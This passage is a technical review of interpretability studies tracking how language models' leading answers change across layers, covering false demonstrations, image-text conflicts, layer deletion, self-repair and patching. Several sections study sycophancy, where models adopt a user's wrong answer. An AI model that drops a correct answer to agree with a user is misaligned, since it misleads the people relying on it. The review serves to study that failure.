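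To find such heads, Halawi and colleagues computed a *prefix-matching score*, which is a head's attention to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the current input, minus its average attention per class to labels that follow inputs of the other classes. When the current input is a vegetable, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to the labels after vegetables and a total of 0.2 to those after sports and animals scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that gives 0.3 to the labels after each class scores zero. Scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers, perhaps because these heads depend on features that the early layers have not yet computed.

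Removing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between false and correct labels. Removing five random heads barely helped. The five heads were selected using only the toy task, so the result on the 14 other datasets is good evidence that they copy labels in general. Removing every head after layer 16 closed about 40% of the gap in average accuracy, so these five may account for most of the late heads' effect, although the two percentages average over datasets in different ways. When half the demonstrations were correct, removing the five heads closed only 15% of the gap on average and widened it on some datasets.

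Halawi and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. On the toy task, the five heads on average raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

### A user's wrong opinion

Language models often agree with a user's wrong claim, which is called *sycophancy*. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added sentences endorsing a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed the user's option pulling ahead at around layer 19 of 32, but the right answer never had a strong lead when the prompt contained an opinion.

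*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study by layer, reaches the same conclusion and explains it. The study compared three versions of each science question. The first was plain, the second included a wrong opinion, and the third had no opinion but swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one, so that the correct letter itself changed. The study kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion and wrongly with it.

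In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens gave each of the four answer letters a probability near 25% up to layer 16, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. From layer 17, the probability of the correct letter rose quickly without the opinion, and the probability of the user's letter rose quickly with it. With the opinion, the model went straight from no visible preference to the wrong answer, so this was not a late reversal.

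Chen and colleagues then inserted the last position's hidden state from the plain run into the other two runs, one layer at a time. In the version with swapped letters, this had almost no effect before layer 17, which confirms that the answer had not yet reached that position. In the version with an opinion, the inserted state began to restore the right answer at about layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last position about five layers before the logit lens showed any answer, so anyone using only the lens would date its influence too late.

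A small group of attention heads before layer 17 carries the user's opinion in Llama. Removing them eliminated most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. The heads had low prefix-matching and copying scores, so they are not ordinary induction heads. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten were the same. Several of the other heads then carried the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

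Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, make a stronger claim, that a wrong hint erases the right answer from the hidden state. They added hints from people of different medical rank to exam questions. When a wrong hint came from a certified physician, the hinted answer overtook the right one at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B. Hints from medical students did less harm. (Wang and colleagues found almost no effect of claimed expertise, but they put the opinion before the question, and Joswin and colleagues put it after.)

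Their evidence for erasure comes from probes trained to read the right letter in runs without hints. In Gemma, on questions where the hint changed the answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But when a model answers correctly, the right letter is also the letter it is about to give, so the probes could have learned to read the model's upcoming answer instead. They would then return the hinted letter on these questions, even if the state still contained the right answer. A probe trained on hinted runs could show whether the right answer was gone.

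Some information about the error appears to survive in other models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports that many of the attention heads that respond most strongly to false statements also respond when a user makes a false claim. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%. Chen and colleagues got less agreement when they removed heads that carry the user's opinion, whereas the heads Pandey removed help the model resist it.

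### Images that contradict text

In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text. They built 5,969 questions about photographs, each with one text that agrees with the image and one that contradicts it. For example, a photograph might show a red car while the text describes a blue one. For each model, they analysed only the questions it had answered correctly five times with the agreeing text, to exclude images it could not interpret.

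Researchers used the logit lens to compare the image's answer with the text's across the layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. When the model wrongly followed the text, the image's answer led on average until the late layers. When the model followed the image, the image's answer led throughout.

Li and colleagues also located the most abrupt change in each path and compared the average log ratio before and after it. The ratio shifted toward the text in 85% of the failures and toward the image in 89% of the successes. Much of this follows from how they sorted the cases, because failures must end with the text ahead and successes with the image ahead. Even if all paths started level and moved at random, most would shift toward the eventual winner. The image's early lead in the failures is better evidence of reversal, provided it doesn't come from a general preference for certain words. Swapping the colours,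 so that the image shows a blue car and the text describes a red one, would test this, because a lead that comes from the image should switch from red to blue.

The same study proposes a correction method called CALRD that needs no training. It takes the leading answer at the layer with the most abrupt change. Let c be that answer's probability there, and ρ the share of it that remains at the output, up to a maximum of 1. The method then mixes the logits of the two layers:

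λ = c × (1 − ρ)

new logits = (1 − λ) × final logits + λ × earlier logits.

Suppose the earlier layer gives red 0.8 and blue 0.2, and the output gives red 0.2 and blue 0.8. Then ρ = 0.25 and λ = 0.6. The mixed logits give red a probability of about 0.57, so the final answer is red instead of blue. The method has no information about which answer is right, so it would also undo a late correction with the same numbers. It helps only if confident answers that later disappear are right more often than the answers that replace them.

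With contradictory text, CALRD raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 42.4% to 49.5% and the stronger Qwen3-VL's from 75.6% to 77.4%. The largest gain for any model and test was 9.4 points. LLaVA-1.6's gain equals about one in eight of its original errors, so either most errors did not involve a confident early answer from the image, or the correction was too weak to restore that answer.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues showed ten models photographs altered to contradict what the models had learned in training, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. The usual answer, "yellow", tends to lead first, and "blue" has to overtake it. The average depth at which this happened ranged from 36% to 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. A model that answers "yellow" may therefore have failed to make a late switch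 to "blue", rather than switching to "blue" and then back.

Poor perception did not cause the failures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared the hidden states for the altered and the ordinary photograph before the typical point of overtaking. The difference was about as large when the model went on to answer wrongly as when it answered correctly, so its size barely predicted which answers would be right (AUROC 0.53). Linear probes could read the true colour with an AUROC above 0.86 only a tenth of the way through the network, and their confidence was almost the same for wrong and correct answers.

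Across seven of the models, success rates correlated closely with the final gap between the two logits (a rank correlation of 0.85). This is almost true by definition, since the larger logit determines the answer. An intervention is better evidence of where the conflict can be influenced. In InternVL2, adding a vector that represents the unusual colours raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3, but by at most 0.3 points near the layer where the image's answer usually takes the lead. As with users' opinions, intervening worked best well before the change became visible.

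### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on counting how many times a letter occurs in a word, with correct answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Here the competing answer comes from the model's tendencies rather than the prompt. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, while LLaMA-3.2-3B gave all three answers about equally often.

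Linear probes on the last token of the word still recovered the right count more than 80% of the time at most layers, and they could do so even when the model answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost between the word and the answer.

When a model answered wrongly, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between its answer and the right one. The last layer raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 points in LLaMA-3.2-3B. In Qwen, that layer's attention heads and feed-forward network both contributed, while in LLaMA almost all the effect came from the feed-forward network. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and instruction-tuned models behaved similarly.

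Datta and colleagues interpret this as suppression of the right answer, but a probability gap also widens when a model becomes more confident. Multiplying the logits 0.2, 0.1 and 0 by ten keeps their order but widens the gap between the top two probabilities from 0.03 to 0.42. The results don't establish that the right count was ever the top answer in the logit lens. The model may have stored it in a form that the output layer could not use, in which case the model did not reverse an answer.

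### Wrong answers that lead first

In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) looked for cases where a tempting wrong answer leads at first and then loses to the right one, the opposite of a late reversal. They gave 18 language models questions such as the capital of Illinois, where the right answer is Springfield but Chicago is tempting because it is much larger. In other questions the wrong answer was not tempting, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

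They used two measures, both based on the log ratio between the right and the wrong answer. *Time to decision* is the first layer from which the right answer stays ahead, or the last layer if it never does. *Change of mind* measures how far the wrong answer's lead shrinks. If m is the lowest log ratio at any layer and f is the final one, then

change of mind = min(0, f) − m

when m is negative, and zero otherwise. For log ratios of −1, −3, −0.5 and 2, the score is 3 and the time to decision is layer 4. If the last value were −1 instead of 2, the score would still be 2, even though the right answer never led. A high score therefore doesn't prove a late correction, and one also has to check the final answer.

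Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, although change of mind was not higher for questions about gender stereotypes or logical arguments. For questions about capital cities, the pattern depended on model size. The small GPT-2 ranked the larger city above the capital at every layer, while Llama-3.1 405B ranked the capital higher at every layer. OLMo-2 13B, which is between them in size, ranked the larger city higher in its middle layers and the capital higher at the end. An earlier study, *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, also found that intuitive answers led in early layers, even when the model's final answer was correct.

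Word frequency may partly explain the early lead. Chicago is a more common name than Springfield, and Paris is more common than Marseille. A lens that favours common names would produce the same contrast without any use of the question. Gupta and colleagues similarly saw common words in early layers. Hu and colleagues got similar results with the tuned lens, but it has the same tendency, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

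Human behaviour provides a separate test of whether these paths are meaningful. Hu and colleagues combined new and earlier experimental data on people's answers and response times, and for some tasks their typing corrections or mouse movements. They first predicted this behaviour from the model's final output, including its uncertainty and the probability of the right answer. Adding a measure of the path across layers improved many of the predictions, but not all. Larger models were not always better at predicting behaviour, and they were worse when the task was sorting animals into categories. The paths therefore contain information beyond the final output about which questions people find difficult. This could be true even if people do not go through the same stages.

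Late layers can also correct an answer in response to an instruction. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a certain word, for example asking for the capital of France but forbidding "Paris". In the logit lens, the forbidden word had almost no probability until layer 22 of 28. On prompts where the word would otherwise have been very likely, its probability then rose whether or not the model ended up using it. The probability peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22 by the end when the model avoided the word, but kept rising to 0.86 when the model used it.

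Rana also checked a popular explanation, that the model fails because it attends more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". It did so in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Any proposed sign of failure needs the same comparison with successes, because a pattern that is equally common in both doesn't explain the failures.

These experiments suggest that which answer leads first depends more on where each answer's support comes from than on which one is right. Answers that the model associates with the question from training, such as the usual colour of a banana or the best-known city in a state, tend to lead early. Information specific to the prompt often takes effect later. False labels in the prompt cause late reversals, while an accurate image or an instruction to avoid the obvious answer causes late corrections. Two kinds of input don't fit this pattern: users' opinions,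 which take effect before any answer is visible, and photographs with contradictory text, where both answers come from the input.

### From constructed conflicts to ordinary inputs

Constructed conflicts show that late reversal can happen, and sometimes why, but not how often it happens in normal use, because the researchers chose inputs likely to produce conflict. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the opinion changed the answer, so their 100% failure rate is a result of the selection. Halawi and colleagues used up to 40 demonstrations with every label wrong. Rana selected prompts to cover the full range of how likely the forbidden word was. Violations rose from 5% of answers at the low end to 44% at the high end, so the average over such a set depends mainly on the mix of prompts.

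The effect on ordinary inputs depends on both the reversal rate and the share of inputs that contain such a conflict. If 1% of prompts contained a misleading statement and a quarter of those led to a late reversal, 0.25% of all prompts would be affected. None of these experiments measures how often ordinary inputs contain a conflict. Natural conflicts may also be less clear-cut than a blue banana or a text that directly contradicts a photograph.

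Model size may matter too. Halawi and colleagues saw no clear effect of size on late reversal in models with up to 20 billion parameters. But in Pandey's study of sycophancy, one sign of a late override, a logit-lens signal that peaks in the middle layers, shrank with size. The excess fell from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to zero in Llama-3.1-70B. Pandey compared only three models, but the result is a reason not to assume that reversals are as common in large models as in small ones.

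## What fails when late layers are removed or weakened

A prediction path can show that an answer changed late, but not what the answer would have been without the late layers. A more direct test is to weaken those layers and see which answers become wrong. If late layers correct errors, the answers that were wrong midway should be wrong without them, while answers that were right all along should stay right.

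Suppose a network classifies two photographs correctly, both with a final lead of 1.5 for the right class. For the first photograph, the six layers add −1, −1, −0.5, +3, +0.5 and +0.5 to the lead. For the second, each layer adds 0.25. Removing layer 4 lowers the first lead to −1.5, which makes the answer wrong, but lowers the second only to 1.25. The final lead is the same for both photographs, so only the way it changes from layer to layer predicts which answer will fail. Answers that late layers change from right to wrong should become right again when those layers are removed, as some of GPT-J's answers did after false demonstrations.

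### Four ways to weaken a layer

*Truncation* stops the network after a certain layer and takes the prediction there. *Dropping* a block (another name for a transformer layer) passes the state on unchanged, so that the following blocks still run. *Scaling* multiplies what the block adds by a factor α:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + α · F(h(ℓ)).

The block is intact at α = 1 and dropped at α = 0. *Low-rank compression* keeps the block running but replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, while a rank-64 version needs 128,000 and keeps the 64 directions in which the matrix has the largest effect.

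Truncating a network after a given layer and applying the model's own output layer gives exactly the logit-lens reading at that depth, so it adds nothing to what the lens shows. Dropping all later blocks, or scaling them to zero, has the same result. Dropping or scaling blocks differs from truncation only when some later block still contributes to the output.

### Sentence pairs that differ in one operator

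In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) tested the prediction on 17 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, most from the Qwen2.5 family. The main test used 278 pairs of sentences that differ in a single operator, such as a negation. Both sentences in a pair have the same two candidate answers, but the operator changes which one is right.

One invented example is the pair "The lamp is on, so the room is" and "The lamp is not on, so the room is", with the candidate answers "bright" and "dark". At each layer, the logit lens gives a margin for each sentence, which is the logit of "bright" minus the logit of "dark". The *difference-in-differences* (DiD) is the first sentence's margin minus the second's.

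| Depth | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, lamp on | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Margin, lamp not on | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| DiD | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

If the lens is biased towards "bright" at some layer regardless of the sentence, it can produce false reversals. This bias adds the same amount to both margins, so the DiD removes it.

Deng defines the *dip* as the furthest the DiD moves in the direction opposite to its final value between 25% and 90% of depth. In the example, the dip is 0.8. The negative DiD means only that the word "not" has so far moved the reading in the wrong direction. The model can still be right about one of the sentences. At 60% of depth, "bright" leads in both, which is correct for the first. Because the dip is the worst value over about two thirds of the layers, random fluctuations around zero would also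 give most pairs a small dip. Comparisons between pairs and between models are therefore more informative than the average dip.

To check the lens, Deng inserted hidden states from midway through the model into a neutral prompt and let the model continue. These states pushed the models toward the wrong answer, and a second measure, the causal dip, records how strongly. On another set of 200 pairs, which test who did what to whom ("role binding"), the causal dip was 0.47 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.29 in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.16 and 0.05 on the first set.

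Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, affected the causal dip differently across model families. It made almost no difference in the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, but raised the dip by 0.14 in the 3B and 7B models and by 0.18 in the 32B model. It raised the dip by 0.06 in Mistral-7B and lowered it by 0.03 in Llama-3-8B. All the models answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, so these differences don't show up in their accuracy.

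### Which answers broke

Deng then scaled down the last 15% of blocks. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the first set fell only from 98% to 95%, even at α = 0. But in the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11% of answers flipped, compared with none in the third with the smallest dips. In role binding, 29.3% flipped in the largest-dip third and 3.4% in the smallest-dip third. Even if none flipped in the middle third, about 11% of all role-binding pairs did, so the overall damage on this task was not negligible.

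Part of this result follows from the definitions. At α = 0, the output is the logit-lens reading at about 85% of depth, which lies inside the window where Deng looks for dips. If the dips were measured with the same lens and a flip means a change in the DiD's sign, every pair that flips must have a dip. The experiment confirms that the last blocks overturned some wrong readings, but an independent test has to leave those blocks running.

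Low-rank compression weakens late layers but leaves them running. When Deng compressed the late feed-forward networks of the 0.5B and 3B models, high-dip pairs were three to seven times as likely to flip as low-dip pairs. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the pairs that failed had an average dip of 0.99, compared with 0.48 for the rest. As the theory predicts, compressing the middle layers of the small models did not flip high-dip pairs disproportionately.

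Other forms of damage to the middle layers, however, did harm answers with the dip more than other answers. These included removing half the channels of the middle feed-forward networks in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compressing the middle layers to low rank in role binding. The dip may therefore identify answers that are vulnerable to structural damage at many depths, not just those that need the late layers.

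*Quantization* rounds the weights to a few levels (eight at 3 bits), usually throughout the network. The dip did not predict which answers this broke. The final margin predicted them somewhat in milder versions of the test (a correlation of about −0.3), so the test could detect a pattern. But the comparison with late compression was uneven, because rounding to 3 bits broke around half of the pairs in the 7B and 8B models, while late compression broke at most 6%.

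### Training the dip away

If dips make answers fragile, a model with smaller dips should be more robust. Deng fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-7B only on the right answers, and another with an added penalty whenever the lens margin favored the wrong answer between 30% and 85% of the model's depth. The table shows results on 240 new pairs, with accuracies for the fine-tuned versions averaged over three training runs.

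| | Untrained | Answers only | With dip penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal dip | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy, intact | 96.7% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy, late layers compressed | 93.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Accuracy, middle layers compressed | 69.6% | 87.2% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, weights rounded to 3 bits | 46.3% | 49.3% | 52.8% |

The penalty reduced the causal dip by 70% and gave a 7-point advantage when the middle layers were compressed. This advantage was statistically significant in two of the three runs. The results for late compression fit the theory less well. Training on answers alone made the dip much larger, yet almost no answers failed when Deng then compressed the late layers. Such training may have widened the final margins enough to protect answers that still depended on a late correction. Both trained versions scored near 100%, so this test could not show whether a smaller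 dip helps.

### How the readout changed the result

For Llama-3-8B, the average dip is 0.72 with the plain logit lens and 0.023 with the causal measure. The thirty-fold ratio could be misleading because the two measures may not share a scale, but they also rank the models differently. Deng's figures imply a lens dip of roughly 0.5 to 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B, smaller than Llama's, but its causal dip was 0.16 to 0.30 in different tests, much larger than Llama's on the same kind of sentence.

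The lens dip still predicted failures in Llama. When Deng dropped an eighth of the blocks late in the network, the pairs that failed had an average lens dip of 1.94, compared with 0.62 for those that survived. This agreement is unsurprising if the dropped blocks were the last ones, because dropping them is the same operation as applying the lens.

The answer format also affected the results. On 96 short scenarios with two options, Llama-3-8B got 54% right when it had to write its choice and 85% right when Deng compared the probabilities of the full option phrases. With written choices, weakening the late blocks flipped 50% of high-dip items and 36% of low-dip ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With full phrases, it flipped 48% of high-dip items and 0% of low-dip ones in Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the failures caused by weakening therefore seem to occur when the model attaches a letter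 to an option, the second of the two stages that Wong and colleagues found.

### Cutting layers before and after the answer appears

*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why models tolerate losing several layers and then suddenly collapse as more are removed. The researchers used the logit lens to compute a margin at each layer, defined as the logit of the right option minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, averaged over many multiple-choice questions. This margin is negative in the early layers and turns positive at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

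Shi and colleagues call the layers before the change the *silent phase* and the later ones the *decisive phase*. In the first 13 layers of Llama3-8B, the lens returns the same option for nearly every question. The predictions then vary more until the right option ranks first. Chen and colleagues found the first visible preference at a similar depth in their study of sycophancy.

To prune a model, Shi and colleagues repeatedly removed the layer that changed the hidden state least. The first layers removed were mostly from the decisive phase, and losing them did little harm. Llama3-8B collapsed after losing 12 layers, the last of which was layer 17, from the silent phase. Shi and colleagues conclude that the silent phase prepares the decision and that cutting it prevents the right answer from ever ranking first.

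The order of removal makes this conclusion uncertain, because the silent layers of Llama3-8B were removed only after most of the decisive ones, when removing any other layer might also have caused a collapse. In Qwen3-4B, the fourth layer removed was layer 2, deep in the silent phase, and the model did not collapse at that point. Across models and tasks, a later transition goes with lower tolerance for pruning (a correlation of −0.96), but with only three models, this may mostly reflect the difference between Qwen3-4B and the two Llamas.

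Shi and colleagues also removed single layers and neighbouring pairs from the otherwise intact Llama3-8B, which avoids the problem of order. The table shows accuracy on six of their seven tasks.

| Task (number of options) | Without 16 | Without 17 | Without 18 | Without 19 | Without 17, 18 | Without 18, 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (4) | 82.8% | 72.3% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 55.0% | 65.7% |
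| HellaSwag (4) | 68.5% | 47.4% | 65.0% | 71.9% | 37.6% | 51.0% |
| MMLU (4) | 64.4% | 57.0% | 61.4% | 64.7% | 41.4% | 54.5% |
| PIQA (2) | 80.3% | 80.6% | 80.9% | 79.9% | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| WinoGrande (2) | 57.2% | 58.1% | 56.8% | 58.1% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| BoolQ (2) | 77.9% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 78.0% | 77.8% |

Layer 17 clearly matters more than its neighbours, but only on the tasks with four options. Without it, the model does as well on the two-option tasks as it does without layer 19. The layer may help the model tell several options apart, or link them to their letters, rather than being needed for decisions in general. Layer 16 is also in the silent phase, but removing it does little harm on any task, so the phase alone doesn't determine how much a layer matters.

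### Deleting one layer at a time

Most layers of a large language model can be removed one at a time without changing most of its predictions. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, and the models were also sensitive to changes in the last layers but robust to changes in the middle ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also reports that only the first layer is crucial, and cites earlier evidence that image networks with residual connections tolerate deletions that ruin networks without such connections.

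These averages don't rule out late corrections. If deleting a layer changes 5% of predictions, those could be the answers that the layer normally corrects. Lad and colleagues propose that the final layers mainly suppress unwanted candidates, which could raise the probability of a right answer or replace it with a wrong one.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested whether later layers depend on a removed layer in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They skipped a layer of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's update changed relative to its original size. If a later layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 3) after the skip, the change is 1/5, or 20%. They took the largest change over several prompts, mostly from ten school mathematics problems.

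Skipping a layer in the second half changed the updates from later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, and barely affected predictions for later tokens. But layers in the second half were about as important for the current prediction as earlier ones. Late layers thus seem to adjust the answer largely independently of one another. This is compatible with late reversal and late correction, since a few independent adjustments can overturn a small lead. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found underused depth across model sizes, training methods and tasks.

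Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder mathematics problems, or questions with more reasoning steps, made the models use later layers more. Their score measures how much layers influence later computation, not when the leading answer settles, so the answer can settle later on hard inputs without that influence shifting to deeper layers.

### When other layers make up for the loss

The main objection to deletion experiments is that later layers may change their own contributions in response to a missing component, which is called *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt, then compared the layer's direct and total effects on the top answer's logit. The *direct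 effect* is what the layer itself contributes to that logit, and the *total effect* is how much the logit changes once the later layers have responded.

In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of the repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late feed-forward networks that normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less.

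*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same phenomenon for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation. Removing a head whose output agrees with the rest of the state makes the state smaller, so normalisation enlarges what remains. This share is mostly irrelevant for a classifier, because rescaling the logits keeps their order.

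Repair need not involve a backup that switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength λ of an important signal in four models that judged statements true or false. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it favours the opposite answer. Within this range, 68 of 81 later units that they examined followed a straight line,

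contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the unit contributes without the signal, and a negative γ means that the unit opposes it. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, a unit contributes −1 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is gone. A deletion experiment would record a repair of 1.5, although the unit followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues found 52 units that opposed the signal in this way.

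Because of these opposing units, an answer's lead can fall in late layers as part of normal processing, without ending in a reversal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences in which the model has to name one of two people. In the four smaller Pythia models tested, the right name's average lead in the logit lens rose above its final value and then fell, because late attention heads suppress the leading name. In the two largest, the lead was greatest at the output.

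The same study found less repair in larger models. When the researchers removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's lead, the 410-million-parameter model recovered the full loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. A layer that seems unnecessary in a small model may therefore matter more in a large one.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, even in an undamaged network, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. The correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's update. When they removed that update entirely, the next layer's update often pointed in the same direction as the missing one instead of opposing it.

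In Shi and colleagues' table, Llama3-8B scores about 82% on ARC-Challenge without layer 18 and 83% without layer 19, but only 66% without both. Each layer may be able to compensate for the loss of the other. Compensation could also explain part of the sudden collapse during pruning, since earlier removals leave fewer layers to compensate for the next one.

The studies account for self-repair to different degrees. Lad and colleagues suggest it as a reason for the robustness they found, but don't separate it from true redundancy. In one test, Csordás and colleagues removed a layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer without passing the change on, so the layers in between could not compensate. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tracked the accuracy of table classifiers at every layer after a skip. Accuracy often dropped at once and then recovered, but it did not recover when TabPFN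 2.5 lost an early layer. Self-repair is least likely to affect Deng's test at α = 0, because no blocks remain after the damaged ones.

### States the network never saw

Removing a layer, like shuffling the layers of TabPFN-3, gives the rest of the network a state unlike any it received in training. The network may then answer wrongly because the next layer or the output layer cannot handle that state, even if the removed layer did nothing specific for that answer.

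How unfamiliar the state is depends on what replaces the missing update. Rushing and Nanda compared replacing it with zeros, with the component's average output, and with its output for unrelated text. For one head in a small Pythia model, all three usually shrank the final state on the tokens where the head mattered most. Zeros shrank it on every one of these tokens, and output for unrelated text on 91% of them. Skipping a layer is the same as replacing its update with zeros, and Lad, Csordás, Shi and Deng all skip layers in their main deletion tests.

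Each of these studies limits the problem in some way. Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring layers, which keeps both updates, did less harm than deleting one. Deng used intermediate values of α as well as zero, and the DiD cancels any constant that the missing blocks would have added to both sentences' margins. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models, which lets the remaining layers adapt to the new states. Fine-tuning partly restored the right option's lead in Llama3-8B after 12 layers were removed, but not after 13 or 14 were, so unfamiliar states are unlikely to explain the whole collapse.

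A stricter test of late correction would replace each late block's update with its average over many inputs. The output layer would still receive any constant adjustment it relies on, and would lose only what the block adds for each particular input. If high-dip answers still failed more often than other answers with equally large final margins, that would be much stronger evidence that the late blocks had corrected them.

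## Replacing hidden states to find the layers that control the answer

Patching replaces part of a network's hidden state with the same part from its run on another input. Because the replacement comes from a real run, the later layers receive a more familiar state than they would if a layer were removed. If the network classifies a cat image as a dog after part of its hidden state is replaced with that part from a run on a dog image, that part controls the answer at that depth.

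### How patching works

Patching starts with two inputs that the network classifies differently, such as a photograph of a cat and one of a dog. Researchers run the network on the dog photograph and store its hidden states. They then run it on the cat photograph, replace part of the hidden state at one layer with the same part from the dog run, and let the remaining layers continue. Repeating this at every layer shows at which layers the swap changes the answer from "cat" to "dog".

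If an experiment replaced the whole state, the remaining layers would have no information about the cat, and the network would answer "dog" at every depth. Most experiments therefore replace the state only at one position in a text, in one region of an image or along one direction. This choice affects which layers appear to control the answer. Patches at the position where a piece of information enters the network work in the early layers and fail once the information has moved elsewhere, while patches at the last position of a prompt, where the answer comes out, work only after the information arrives there.

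A readout can't show which layers control the answer, because it can pick up information that no later layer uses. If a probe tells cats from dogs by a number in the hidden state that no later layer uses, copying that number from a run on a dog image into a run on a cat image leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

The simplest measure of a patch is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose answer changes to the donor's. A finer one is the recovery

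R = (patched lead − original lead) / (donor lead − original lead),

where the lead is the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the original answer. If dog has a lead of −2 in the cat's run, +4 in the dog's run and +1 in the patched run, R is 3/6, or 0.5, and the answer has already flipped. *Test, then Route* (2026), a patching study of how language models follow conditional rules, counts a flip only if the two permitted answers keep at least 30% of the probability between them. Without such a rule, a patch that merely wrecked the output could count as a success, because one of the two answers would still score higher than the other.

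### An answer that arrives within one layer

Rana used averaged states instead of a single donor, which is possible because many of the study's factual questions share an answer. The *centroid* of answer a at a given layer is the average last-position state

c(a) = (1/n) Σ h(q),

where the sum runs over the n training questions q that the model answered with a, rightly or wrongly. The centroid of Argentina, for example, combines questions about people, towns and films.

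As in the first section, an answer is readable if the question's state lies closest to the centroid of the answer the model gives. In all four models, the share of readable answers jumps within a single layer, which Rana calls the onset layer.

| Model | Layers | Onset layer (depth) | Readable one layer earlier | Readable at onset | Errors corrected at 90% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 (47%) | 32% | 71% | 97% |
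| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 (62%) | 35% | 83% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 (62%) | 35% | 74% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 (71%) | 28% | 67% | 94% |

About a third of the answers are readable before the jump. Chance explains only 6% to 8%, and a readout based on the question's spelling reaches 11% to 18%. The rest may come from what a model associates with a name before it retrieves the fact.

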